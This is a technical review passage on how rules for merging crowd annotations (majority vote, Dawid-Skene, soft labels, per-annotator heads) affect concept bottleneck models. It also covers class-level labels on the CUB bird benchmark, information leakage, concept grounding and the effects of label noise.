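Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a rule for combining patient histories taken by different doctors when nobody knows the true answers. The rule takes a table of who gave which label to which item. It produces a probability for each possible label of each item and a table of error rates for each annotator, called a confusion matrix. For a yes/no concept, the matrix needs only two numbers: how often the annotator says yes when the concept is present, and how often they say yes when it is absent.

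Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give a worked example in which the model overturns a majority. In terms of bird concepts, suppose that 20% of bellies are red and that three annotators have these matrices:

| Annotator | Says yes when the belly is red | Says yes when it is not | Answer for this image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Yes |
| B | 65% | 30% | Yes |
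| C | 90% | 20% | No |

The model multiplies how common each possibility is by the chance of seeing these three answers:

- red: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- not red: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability of "red" is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 0.11. A and B say "yes" so readily that their "yes" answers are weak evidence, while C rarely misses a red belly, so C's "no" is strong evidence.

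Nobody knows these percentages in advance, so a program estimates them by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps described in *CrowdAgent* (2025). The program can start by using the vote shares as a first guess at the truth. It compares each annotator's labels with that guess to fill in the matrices, then uses the matrices to recalculate the probability of each label, as above. It repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. This method can correct for an annotator who is consistently too generous and ignore one who says yes to everything.

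These models assume that each image has one true label and that annotators' errors are independent given that label. Xu and Jurgens (2026) point out in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of methods for handling disagreement, that the models therefore attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators rather than ambiguous items.

The program can treat a narrower definition of "red" as an error. Suppose 100 images show 20 clearly red bellies, 60 that are clearly not red and 20 rufous ones. As before, five people from the pool label each image, nobody makes accidental errors, and 40% of the pool use the narrow definition. The initial vote labels most rufous bellies "red". Measured against that guess, the annotators with the narrow definition seem to miss many red bellies. The program therefore gives their "no" less weight and labels more rufous bellies "red", which makes the same annotators appear even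 less accurate.

If everyone has labelled enough images, the process ends with estimates that the narrow group misses about half of all red bellies and the broad group makes almost no errors. Two yeses from the broad group then outweigh three noes from the narrow group. About 99% of rufous bellies are labelled "red", compared with 68% under majority vote. The labels are now consistent, but they no longer reflect the minority's definition, and the estimated error rates don't distinguish people who hold that definition from people who missed half of the red bellies through carelessness.

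Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, found the same pattern in a larger simulation. They created 150 annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in another, and gave each of 500 items five labels. As the groups differed on more items, majority vote, Dawid-Skene and three related methods still recovered the larger group's answers but got more of the smaller group's wrong. Ivey and colleagues warn that a developer using such methods could mistake good annotators for bad ones.

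The NUTMEG method estimates a separate true label for each group, as well as how often each annotator answers carelessly. It requires the developer to know or guess which group each annotator belongs to, and it needs enough people from each group. When a group made up 30% of the pool, five labels per item were enough to recover its answers 92% of the time, but a group that made up 10% would have needed more than 15 labels per item.

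### Vote shares as soft labels

Instead of choosing a winner, a developer can record that three of five annotators said yes as a soft label of 0.6. The calculation needs only the vote counts. The usual loss for a yes/no concept accepts such a value without any change to the model. With q as the concept score, the loss is

−[0.6 log q + 0.4 log(1 − q)],

which is smallest when q = 0.6. The model therefore learns to predict how split people will be.

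This rule assumes that the annotators are a fair sample of the people whose judgment matters and that every answer deserves equal weight. Saravanan and colleagues showed that a share of 0.6 doesn't distinguish between people split between two firm opinions and people who are all unsure.

Five votes give only a rough estimate of the share of annotators who would say yes. If 60% of the pool would say yes, exactly three out of five do so in only 35% of draws. In another 34%, four or five say yes, so the label is at least 0.8. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) tested whether this matters using CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles with about 50 human labels each. It compared training on vote shares with training on one individual vote at a time, changing the vote on each pass through the data. When the vote is picked at random, both methods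 minimise the same loss on average. They did equally well with all the votes available. With samples of 5 to 50 votes, training on individual votes matched the full range of human answers slightly better, but each comparison had only five repetitions.

Soft labels can also be calculated with a softmax, but this needs more care because the result depends on the number of votes as well as their proportions. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes this method, which replaces each vote count c with e^c before calculating shares, so that a label with no votes still gets a small probability. A 3–2 split gives the leading label a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.6. A 30–20 split has the same proportions but gives the leading label more than 0.9999, which is almost the same as a majority vote.

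### Keeping each annotator's labels separate

The remaining option is to postpone the merging. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) proposes a model for subjective text tasks that trains on every label, along with its annotator's identity, and predicts each annotator's labels separately. One shared network processes the text, and each annotator has a separate final layer, or head.

This assumes that each person has labelled enough items to learn from and that their answers reflect a stable view, but neither is guaranteed. Xu and Jurgens cite an experiment in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. A head trained on such answers learns the annotators' mistakes as well as their opinions.

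Kovashka and Grauman's work on shoe and scene attributes shows how much data this takes. They trained a separate classifier for each person on about ten of that person's labels per attribute, then tested how well it predicted the same person's other labels. For nine of the 12 attributes (all but "ornate", "fashionable" and "modern"), it did worse than a single classifier trained on everyone's majority vote. When they instead adjusted the majority-vote classifier to each person, it improved for 11 of the 12, so other people's labels are useful even for predicting the labels of someone who disagrees with them.

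Someone must also decide how to combine the heads' predictions when the model has to give one answer. Averaging them loses much of the disagreement that the separate heads were meant to preserve. *Dealing with Disagreements* warns that weighting some heads more heavily to better predict the majority could marginalise minority views even more than a majority vote does. It also notes a privacy risk, since the model contains a profile of each annotator's opinions.

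### Comparisons on real data

Experiments comparing these rules seem to contradict each other, largely because they define a correct answer differently. Dawid-Skene does best in simulations where each item has one true label. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), simulated annotators made independent errors and some deliberately answered wrongly. Dawid-Skene recovered six to seven percentage points more of the true labels than majority vote, but only 3.0 to 3.5 points more when no annotators deliberately answered wrongly.

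The advantage is less reliable with real annotators. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) compared aggregation rules on six datasets of images, text and music whose true labels experts had confirmed. Dawid-Skene did well on photographs of lookalike animals, where annotators tend to confuse particular species. Models borrowed from exam research, which estimate each annotator's ability and each item's difficulty, were the most dependable across all six datasets, but their margins over the next-best rule were small.

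Wullschleger and colleagues then trained classifiers on the labels. No method significantly beat majority vote on both F1 and calibration. F1 is an accuracy score that counts misses and false alarms. Calibration is whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, so a well-calibrated model that is 70% confident is right 70% of the time. They did not tune each method individually, and doing so might have changed the ranking. They too caution that estimates of an annotator's ability may be biased against people with valid minority views.

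Soft labels have a clearer advantage when the goal is to predict how people will answer. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained otherwise identical classifiers on soft labels and on majority votes. With soft labels, the gap between the model's probabilities and the annotators' vote shares (measured as KL divergence) was 32% smaller for ambiguous images, 13% smaller for pairs of sentences with 100 annotators each, and 16% smaller for the politeness of messages. Singh and colleagues give 32% as the average reduction, but their results support that figure only for the images. Soft labels also raised accuracy on the sentence pairs from 51.8% to 55.3%, but made no significant difference to accuracy on the other two tasks.

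Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also found that soft labels gave much better calibration than majority vote on CIFAR-10H, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 2 percentage points instead of 7. But Wullschleger and colleagues found soft labels poorly calibrated across their six datasets, probably because they judged calibration against expert answers. On the lookalike animals, the average annotator was right only 66% of the time, so a model that reproduces the annotators' doubts is less confident than it should be. Soft labels help when the model should learn the annotators' disagreement, but they can hurt when annotators disagree because they don't know the answer.

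Disputed items are the hardest test of a merging method. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) used HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts that three people each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed about nearly half of the posts, and 43% of the disputes in the test set were only over whether a post was hateful or offensive. In 58% of pairs of annotators who chose different labels, at least half of the words that either person highlighted as evidence were highlighted by both, which points to different thresholds more than to careless reading.

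| Training labels | Accuracy on agreed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong on hateful/offensive disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 65% |
| One head per annotator, averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 50% |

None of the three methods improved accuracy on disputed posts, but soft labels and separate heads made the model less confident in its mistakes. Accuracy is a poor measure here because it requires a single correct label, so a model that correctly predicted a two-to-one split would score no higher for it. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem has to be fixed earlier, for example by replacing the three categories with a scale of harm.

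Soft labels may help more with subtle concepts that most annotators tend to miss. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) studies arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Annotators disagreed most about the implicit arguments, and majority vote tended to label them "none". A model trained on soft labels found 70.6% of the implicit cases, compared with 60.8% for one trained on majority votes. The models also had different training objectives, which may explain part of the difference.

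Ivey and colleagues used NUTMEG to estimate separate labels for groups defined by gender, age, race or education, then trained models on these labels to predict ratings of politeness and offensiveness. The models predicted each group's politeness ratings better than models trained on majority votes or on each annotator's labels separately. There was no significant difference for offensiveness, probably because people's views of it varied in ways that the demographic groups did not capture.

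### What this implies for a CBM

No published study appears to compare these merging rules inside a CBM. The closest work is by Mukherjee and colleagues, whose model learns concept scores from one label per concept and uses a separate output to predict disagreement. Their experiments compare methods of estimating uncertainty rather than merging labels.

But the concept predictor g is an ordinary classifier, so the merging rule should affect its scores as it does other classifiers'. In the earlier example, 60% of the pool would call a rufous belly red. A well-calibrated g that has seen many such bellies will give a score close to the average label they received, which is 0.60 with soft labels, 0.68 with a majority of five, 0.85 with a majority of 25 and 0.99 with Dawid-Skene. With an expert who doesn't count rufous as red, it is close to 0. Someone inspecting the model could see any of these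 scores next to "red belly" for the same bird, with no sign that the difference came from how the developer merged the labels.

The effect on the species prediction is harder to foresee. In independent training, f also learns from the merged labels. If these are soft, f receives a value of 1 only when every annotator marked the concept as present. A person who later corrects a disputed concept to 1 would then give f a higher value than it received for similar birds in training. In joint training, the species loss also affects the concept scores, so better-calibrated labels may not lead to better-calibrated scores.

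### What each rule discards, and what to record

| Rule | What it discards | What a developer needs to try another rule |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | How close the vote was, and who was outvoted | Every individual answer |
| Expert adjudication | The annotators' views on cases the expert decides | The answers from before the expert's decision |
| Dawid-Skene | Definitions that differ consistently from the consensus | Every answer with its annotator's identity |
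| Soft labels | Whether the same people always dissent | Every answer with its annotator's identity |
| Separate labels | Nothing before training, but averaging the heads discards minority answers | The individual predictions, and the rule that combined them |

A developer can apply any of these rules later if the dataset stores each answer with a pseudonymous annotator number. Repeated questions, a "can't tell" option, and a record of the instructions and of any annotators the developer removed would also help. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that developers can get high agreement scores by removing people or labels that diverge from the rest, and that such scores show how uniform the remaining answers are, not how good they are.

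Checking whether a merging rule favours one group requires information about annotators' backgrounds, which is sensitive. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) examined a set of sentiment labels that included this information. White annotators agreed with the merged label more than Black annotators did (0.42 compared with 0.37 on average). The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group.

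Few datasets include even annotator ID numbers, according to Xu and Jurgens. Kovashka and Grauman used two image collections that already had attribute labels, but they paid for new labels because their method required a record of who gave each one. Each CUB photograph has only one worker's answers, so developers can merge labels only across photographs of the same species, as Koh and colleagues did.

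## Class-level labels on the bird benchmark and what models learn from them

Koh and colleagues assigned concept labels to each species by majority vote. If workers had marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow photograph received the label "black wing". These labels are class-level, meaning that all images of a species share the same 112 values. The knee x-ray labels are instance-level, meaning that radiologists recorded them for each x-ray separately.

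The vote was meant to remove noise. CUB has about 59 photographs per species, so a few careless answers rarely change the result. But the annotators were looking at different birds, including males and females, adults and juveniles, and birds with the relevant part hidden, so the vote overrides correct labels for unusual birds as well as mistakes. Koh and colleagues list these exceptions and call the shared values an approximation that is "mostly true".

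Majority voting can also produce wrong labels when workers disagree systematically. Suppose 28 of 59 workers call a species' belly red, 26 call it rufous and five choose another colour. Neither red nor rufous has a majority, so the vote marks both as absent, although 54 of the workers saw a reddish belly.

Researchers still use these labels. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) follows the same procedure for CUB. It also uses Animals with Attributes 2, an image collection whose 85 attributes each have one value per kind of animal.

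### Two sets of labels for the same photographs

Saralajew and colleagues compared the workers' original answers, which are still available, with the class-level labels for all 112 concepts. The two agreed on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Agreement was only 84% among the answers that workers had marked "definitely", about 55% of the total, so doubtful answers explain little of the mismatch.

Most concepts are absent from most images, so the 82% includes many easy agreements on "absent". Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, looked only at images of species that the vote labelled with a given attribute. Across the 17 attributes they examined, the worker's answer matched the vote in 57.5% of cases.

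In 64–65% of the conflicts that Saralajew and colleagues found, the worker saw a concept in the image that the vote had marked absent for the species. In the rest, the vote had marked the concept present and the worker had not. Because "absent" labels are far more common, a "present" label is still more likely than an "absent" one to conflict with the worker's answer.

The audit gives three reasons for the conflicts. Some parts are hidden, such as the legs in a photograph whose class-level labels include a leg colour. Some concepts occur only in one sex or plumage and are outvoted when the class-level labels are set. Workers also make mistakes, such as marking body and tail concepts in a photograph that shows only the head. Agreement was lower for tails and fine details of shape than for overall colour and size, which are usually visible.

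The 18% mismatch therefore includes real variation within a species as well as disagreement between people. A worker who calls a belly rufous when the voted label is red creates a mismatch, but so does a worker who correctly reports that a female has a brown belly when most of the photographs show red males.

### Why 95% concept accuracy is suspicious

Saralajew and colleagues trained a joint CBM and a CEM on the class-level labels, and both matched about 95% of those labels on test images. A model that output what the workers saw would have matched about 82%. To exceed that, a model has to output values typical of the species even when the photograph does not show them. A model that recognises a raven can get all 112 values right without using the wing, beak or belly, because every raven image has the same class-level labels.

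The 82% is only an approximate limit, because the workers were not experts and a careful ornithologist would probably agree with the vote more often than they did. But nobody can tell a bird's leg colour from a photograph in which the legs are hidden, so at least some of the extra accuracy must come from other parts of the image.

Bader and colleagues tested this more directly by generating 38,400 realistic pictures of birds with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. They kept only pictures in which an image-reading AI model could clearly identify the new attribute. Volunteers who checked a sample picked the new attribute 94% of the time. An independently trained CBM with 96.7% concept accuracy on CUB detected it only 40.8% of the time, and in about half of the pictures it still predicted the original attribute. A CEM detected the new attribute 45.7% of the time.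 Such birds do not exist, so this is a harsh test, but a model that had learned what a yellow crown looks like should usually recognise one on a blue jay.

### What the concepts alone can predict

If a CBM used only the named concepts, its species accuracy would depend on how much those concepts reveal about the species. Saralajew and colleagues estimated this by giving classifiers the workers' 112 yes/no answers for each photograph, but not the photograph itself. They tried logistic regression, a small neural network and a method based on decision trees. The neural network did best, naming the right species 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. The researchers left out the class-level labels because each species has its own list of values, which a classifier could memorise.

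The joint CBM and the CEM reached 72.6% and 76.9% accuracy when trained on class-level labels. Exceeding 37.5% does not prove that a model used information from outside the concepts, because the workers' mistakes lower that figure and a yes/no answer discards detail that a concept score can keep, such as whether a belly is slightly or intensely red. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5% as the middle of a reference band without exact limits. Accuracy far above the band is a reason to find out where the additional information comes from.

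### Information that bypasses the concept scores

Researchers call it leakage when concept scores or embeddings carry information about the final label beyond what the named concepts express. Margeloiu and colleagues gave an early demonstration on knee x-rays by training models with a single concept each. A classifier given the recorded value of that concept made a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 in grading arthritis. The jointly trained models also used only one concept score, but their errors were 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. The single score must have carried information about the grade that the concept did not. The knee labels are instance-level, so class-level voting is not the only cause of leakage.

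Saralajew and colleagues measured leakage on CUB with probes, simple linear classifiers that predict the species from one part of a trained model. If a probe given only the concept scores does as well as the model, the scores are enough to account for the model's predictions.

| Model | Training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on concept scores | Probe on scores rounded to yes/no | Probe on embeddings |
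|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | Class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| CEM | Class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| CBM | Instance-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |
| CEM | Instance-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |

The CEM was 7 points more accurate than the probe on its scores with class-level labels, and 15 points more accurate with instance-level labels. A probe on its embeddings recovered nearly all of the difference. Someone who reads only a CEM's scores therefore misses part of what determines its answer. The CBM's smaller gaps are harder to interpret because its label predictor was trained together with the rest of the model, while the probe was fitted afterwards.

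Rounding the scores to yes or no is a common remedy for leakage, because it removes the information in the decimals. With class-level labels, rounding made almost no difference, because the pattern of yes and no answers already nearly identifies the species. With instance-level labels, rounding removed more information, but the CBM's rounded scores still predicted the species better than the workers' answers did (52.1% vs. 37.5%).

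### Limiting what each concept score can use

Species information can also enter the concept scores themselves. To find out how, Saralajew and colleagues built a model that allowed them to control how much of the image each score could depend on. It computes a separate list of features for each concept i at every position (u, v) in the image, written z_i(u, v), and compares it with a learned list for that concept, p_i. The concept's score is the best match anywhere in the image:

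s_i = max over (u, v) of cos(z_i(u, v), p_i).

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, whatever their size. In a standard CBM, the score also grows with the size of the lists, and size accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores in one test. Fixing the sizes hardly changed concept accuracy (82.8% to 81.6%) but reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, so the size of the scores had carried much of the information about the species.

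They then varied the receptive field, the area of the image that each feature depends on. They trained each version of the model on class-level concept labels alone and used a probe to predict the species from its scores.

| Area each feature depends on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
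| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Most of the species information in the first model's scores therefore depended on seeing more than a small patch. With 33-pixel patches, accuracy fell to 43%, close to the reference band. Some of the decline is a real loss, since a nine-pixel patch is too small to show the shape of a wing. Switching to a different network may also have changed more than the receptive field, so the figures do not show exactly where accuracy comes from.

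Jointly training the 33-pixel model to predict both concepts and species brought back some species information, raising the probe's accuracy from 43% to 55%. But the added species training also made the scores match the concepts they were named after less closely, and concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

### Heads that stand in for bellies

A concept score is grounded if it depends on the evidence a person would use to judge that concept. Several earlier tests had found poor grounding on CUB. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a score, and found that wing concepts depended on the whole bird and leg colour did not depend on the legs. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the most important area for each concept contained the right body part. For standard CBMs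 built on eight networks, it did so only 12% to 26% of the time. In one photograph, removing the bird's head lowered the probability of "grey forehead" only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

Saliency maps are approximate, and Margeloiu and colleagues warn that they may be poorly suited to concepts. The 33-pixel model avoids this problem because each score comes from one known patch. Saralajew and colleagues counted a concept as correctly located if the centre of that patch was within about 34 pixels, in a 224-pixel-wide image, of the relevant body part. They trained the model once on class-level labels and once on instance-level labels.

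With class-level labels, the model correctly located 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, a ratio of 4.4. With instance-level labels, the figures were 59% and 46%, a ratio of 1.3. The model was the same in both cases, so this is the audit's best evidence that the labels affect grounding.

Class-level labels give every image of a species the same concept values, so any patch that identifies the species also predicts its belly colour. The head is often the most distinctive part of a bird, and the model can learn to use it to predict belly, wing and tail concepts. Instance-level labels make this less reliable, because two birds with similar heads may have different belly labels.

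But instance-level labels did not solve the problem. The model located fewer than 9% of tail and leg concepts correctly with either set of labels. In a stricter test, the researchers took concepts that describe different parts in the same way, such as a white belly and a white throat, and checked whether the patch was closer to the correct part than to the other. The patch was closer to the correct part in 51.9% of cases with class-level labels and 56.9% with instance-level labels; chance would give 50%. Both tests included only concepts that the model had correctly predicted as present, so they do not show what causes false alarms.

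Bader and colleagues also found mixed results for instance-level labels. With these labels, an independently trained CBM wrongly detected the missing attribute in about 26% of the altered pictures, down from 48% with class-level labels. But it also detected the new attribute less often, in 32.8% of pictures instead of 40.8%.

### Hiding the evidence

A grounded score should fall when the relevant part of the bird is hidden. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) reports that masking even large areas around the tail barely changed confident predictions about tail colour and shape. It suggests that the models used correlated features, such as the colour of the chest, perhaps because the tail is hidden in some training images.

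Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part that each concept describes and compared the effect with blurring a random area. In the 33-pixel model trained on class-level labels, blurring the part lowered scores by an average of 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, which was 0.355 more than blurring a random area did. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, but blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135.

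The CEM's concept scores fell by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, 0.017 more than when a random area was blurred. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. Someone comparing the concept scores before and after the blurring would see almost no difference and could not tell from them why the prediction had changed.

Class-level labels reward this behaviour. During training, a bird with a hidden tail has the same tail labels as a bird of the same class with a visible tail, so a concept predictor fits its training labels by keeping its score unchanged when the tail disappears.

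The audit did not test interventions, but poor grounding is a reason to expect problems with them. If the score for "white belly" comes from the head, the label predictor is trained to use that score as information about the head. Someone who looks at the belly and corrects the score is then changing the model's information about the head. It is not known how often this makes the species prediction worse, or how far the audit's figures apply to other datasets.

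### The case for allowing leakage

Most research on CBMs treats leakage as a defect. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that models often need some of it. Developers can rarely list every concept that matters for a task. If the list leaves out scales, for example, a model that uses only the listed concepts may be unable to identify reptiles. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), CEMs are one of several designs that let leakage supply the missing information.

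Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The conditions use conditional mutual information, I(U; V | W), which measures how much V reveals about U when W is already known. Y is the species, X the image and C the true concept values. The model's representation of each concept has a part that an intervention replaces, C̄_i, and a remainder, R_i. R denotes all the remainders together.

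- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders contain everything the image reveals about the species that the concepts do not.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, all other representations) ≈ I(Y; C_i | all other concepts). The replaceable part contributes what the concept itself would, so that changing it has the intended effect.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss for the error in the species prediction when every concept is set to its recorded value. The model then has to use corrected concepts well, while the remainders supply what is missing.

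The main experiment kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. An independently trained CBM, which allows little leakage, identified 47.6% of species correctly. A model with 500 extra unnamed features and the new loss identified 73.3%. It predicted the named concepts almost equally well and stayed more accurate as a program corrected those concepts. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five features with the most weight were the same in both models, compared with 2.0 without the new loss. The average was 4.5 for two independent CBMs that differed only in their random starting points.

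Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do harm. Without the new loss, several leaky models with 22 concepts gained nothing from corrections. But Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the harm depends on how developers train the model, and that a strict bottleneck with missing concepts is less accurate than a leaky model and explains its predictions just as incompletely.

This is a good argument against judging a model by leakage alone, and Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be benign. But the bird experiments do not show that it is benign for a person looking at a photograph, because they use class-level labels for both training and testing. A model that predicts "white belly" from the bird's head still scores well on concept accuracy. The corrections also use class-level values, so they describe the species even when the bird in the picture differs. More accurate predictions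 after such corrections show that the model can use hints about the species, but they do not show that it can use what a person sees.

The two papers disagree about whether the 112 concepts are complete. Espinosa Zarlenga calls them complete "by construction", because each species has its own list of values. Saralajew and colleagues call them incomplete, because the workers' answers for individual photographs identify the species only 37.5% of the time. The first claim is true of the class-level labels and the second of the instance-level labels. A person correcting a CBM can judge only from the photograph, so the instance-level labels are closer to what that person could supply.

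## What wrong concept labels do to predictions, explanations and corrections

The class-level labels on CUB are often wrong for a particular photograph, but they are consistent, because every raven has the same 112 values. Labels that are wrong in some images and right in others cause different problems. Koh and colleagues expected CBMs to be most effective when concept labels contain little noise compared with the final labels. Park, Mun and colleagues tested the opposite case in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* by deliberately corrupting training labels and measuring how well the models then predicted species, represented concepts and responded to corrections.

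### Flipping labels at random

The researchers started with the usual labels for CUB and Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) and independently reversed each yes/no concept label with probability γ. At γ = 0.2, this reverses about 22 of the 112 concept labels for each bird photograph. They also swapped each species label for a different one, chosen at random, with probability γ. Their main experiments used independent training, in which g and f learn separately from the recorded concept labels.

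| Labels flipped (γ) | Species accuracy on CUB | Concept accuracy | Wrong concepts per image, out of 112 | Species accuracy after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 96.5% | 4 | 99.8% |
| 10% | 57.7% | 93.8% | 7 | 98.4% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 91.6% | 9 | 95.7% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 89.1% | 12 | 89.4% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 16 | 53.1% |

At 40% noise the model almost never identifies the right species, although its concept accuracy still looks respectable. The number of wrong concept values per image (fourth column, calculated from the third) helps to explain why. With 112 concepts, the 3.5% error rate after clean training means about four wrong values per image, and the 14.6% error rate at 40% noise means about 16. The label predictor f can tolerate a few errors. If errors were independent, fewer than 2% of images would have all 112 concepts right even after clean training,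 yet that model identified 74.3% of species. Sixteen errors are far more than f can tolerate, because similar species differ in only a few concepts.

A linear f also makes some errors affect the prediction much more than others. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) points out that a weighted sum can amplify an error in a heavily weighted concept. The paper corrupted up to half of the concept values fed to trained models at test time. An alternative that compared the whole list of concept values with a typical list for each class lost less accuracy. In experiments by Park and colleagues, adding a second layer to f made it slightly less accurate at every noise level they tried.

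AwA2 was more robust than CUB. Accuracy in naming the animal fell from 86.5% to 82.3% at 20% noise and to 41.9% at 40%. AwA2 has only 50 kinds of animal and about 750 images of each, compared with 59 per species in CUB, so random errors are more likely to average out.

These noise levels are easier to judge when converted into disagreement between people. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) sets out the standard model of random annotator error, in which each annotator independently reverses the true answer with a fixed probability. If two annotators both have error rate ε, exactly one of them errs, and so they disagree, with probability 2ε(1 − ε). The 18% average disagreement that Wu and colleagues found for facial attributes would correspond to an error rate of 10%. An error rate of 40% would produce disagreement on 48% of images, which is close to what they found for pointy noses and oval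 faces. The collapse to 4.0% therefore describes a dataset in which annotators disagree about every concept roughly as often as they do about the worst facial attributes. The 17-point loss at 10% noise is a better guide to ordinary amounts of error, if the errors are random.

### Wrong concepts and wrong species

Park and colleagues also corrupted the concept labels and the species labels separately. Wrong concept labels alone did almost as much damage as both together, while wrong species labels did comparatively little. The researchers attribute the smaller effect of wrong species labels to f, a single linear layer with little capacity to memorise them. Independent training does not use the species labels to train g.

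However, the comparison is less even than it looks, because the same γ removes much more information from a yes/no label than from a choice among 200 species. At 40% noise, the right species keeps 60% of the labels and each of the 199 wrong ones receives about 0.2%, so the right species is still about 300 times as common as any single wrong one. For a yes/no concept, the split is 60% to 40%, so the right answer is only 1.5 times as common as the wrong one.

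*Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested the effect of wrong final labels using artificial puzzle boards of handwritten digits, each labelled valid or invalid. With 30% of the final labels flipped, a CBM lost about five percentage points of accuracy and an ordinary network lost about 20. A CBM with the correct rule built in, instead of a learned f, lost no accuracy. The bottleneck therefore seems to protect against wrong final labels if the concept labels are sound.

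### Concept scores that stop matching their names

Accuracy checks only whether a concept score falls on the right side of a cut-off. To examine the model's representation of each concept more closely, Park and colleagues used the concept alignment score, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced with the CEM. A program groups test images by how the model represents one concept, such as "blue upperparts", and then checks whether the images in each group have the same recorded label. For concept labels C and groups Π, it calculates

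h = 1 − H(C | Π) / H(C),

where H(C) is the uncertainty (entropy) about the label before the group is known, and H(C | Π) is what remains afterwards. Suppose half of 100 birds have blue upperparts. If the model's representations form two groups of 50, with a 45–5 split in one and a 5–45 split in the other, h is 0.53. If both groups are split 25–25, h is 0. The final score averages h over all concepts and over many different numbers of groups.

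On CUB, the score fell from 84.3% with clean labels to 71.8% at 20% noise and 58.4% at 40%. On AwA2, it fell from 76.4% to 68.5% at 40% noise. The decline is more informative than the values, because very small groups tend to contain a single label by chance and raise the average. A poorly grounded model can also score well on CUB, because the score there is calculated from the species-wide votes.

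Joint training makes the problem harder to notice. The table gives CUB results for the three ways of training a CBM. Independent and sequential training share a concept predictor, so their concept accuracy is the same.

| Labels flipped | Species accuracy, independent | Species accuracy, sequential | Species accuracy, joint | Concept accuracy, independent and sequential | Concept accuracy, joint |
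|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 75.2% | 93.8% | 85.9% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 59.3% | 69.2% | 91.6% | 78.4% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 47.0% | 59.8% | 89.1% | 67.6% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 6.1% | 50.1% | 85.4% | 57.3% |

At 40% noise, the joint model identifies the right species half the time, even though its scores are wrong for about 48 of the 112 concepts. Much of the species information in its scores must therefore come from leakage. When the concept labels are unreliable, the species loss can still train the scores to predict species. A developer who compared models only on species accuracy would choose this one, but its explanations would be wrong about nearly half of the concepts. A CEM had similar results at the same noise level, with 54.5% species accuracy and 60.0% concept accuracy.

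Sequential training probably beats independent training because it trains f on g's scores instead of the noisy labels. At 30% noise, only 70% of the training labels are correct, but g averages out many of the flipped labels and predicts 89% of concepts correctly.

### The concepts that fail

Labels were flipped equally often for every concept, but some concepts lost more accuracy than others. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy falls by more than the average across all 112 concepts, and about 23% met this definition. Some concepts will exceed the average whenever the losses are uneven, so the accuracy gap between susceptible concepts and the rest is more informative than the 23%. At 20% noise, accuracy was 66.5% for susceptible concepts and 99.0% for the rest. At 40% noise, the figures were 39.6% and 98.6%.

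The researchers suggest that susceptible concepts may be more ambiguous, and note that many concepts are rare and that noise hides rare ones most easily. Chance does not explain the susceptibility, because mostly the same concepts were susceptible each time the researchers drew new random flips. Ambiguity among annotators cannot have affected which labels the program flipped, but an ambiguous concept may be harder to learn even without flipped labels.

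An accuracy of 39.6% is worse than tossing a coin, which suggests that the model falls back on the most common answer when noise makes a concept too hard to recognise. For example, if a species has white upperparts but most birds do not, a model that defaults to "absent" will be right about most birds but wrong about nearly every bird of that species.

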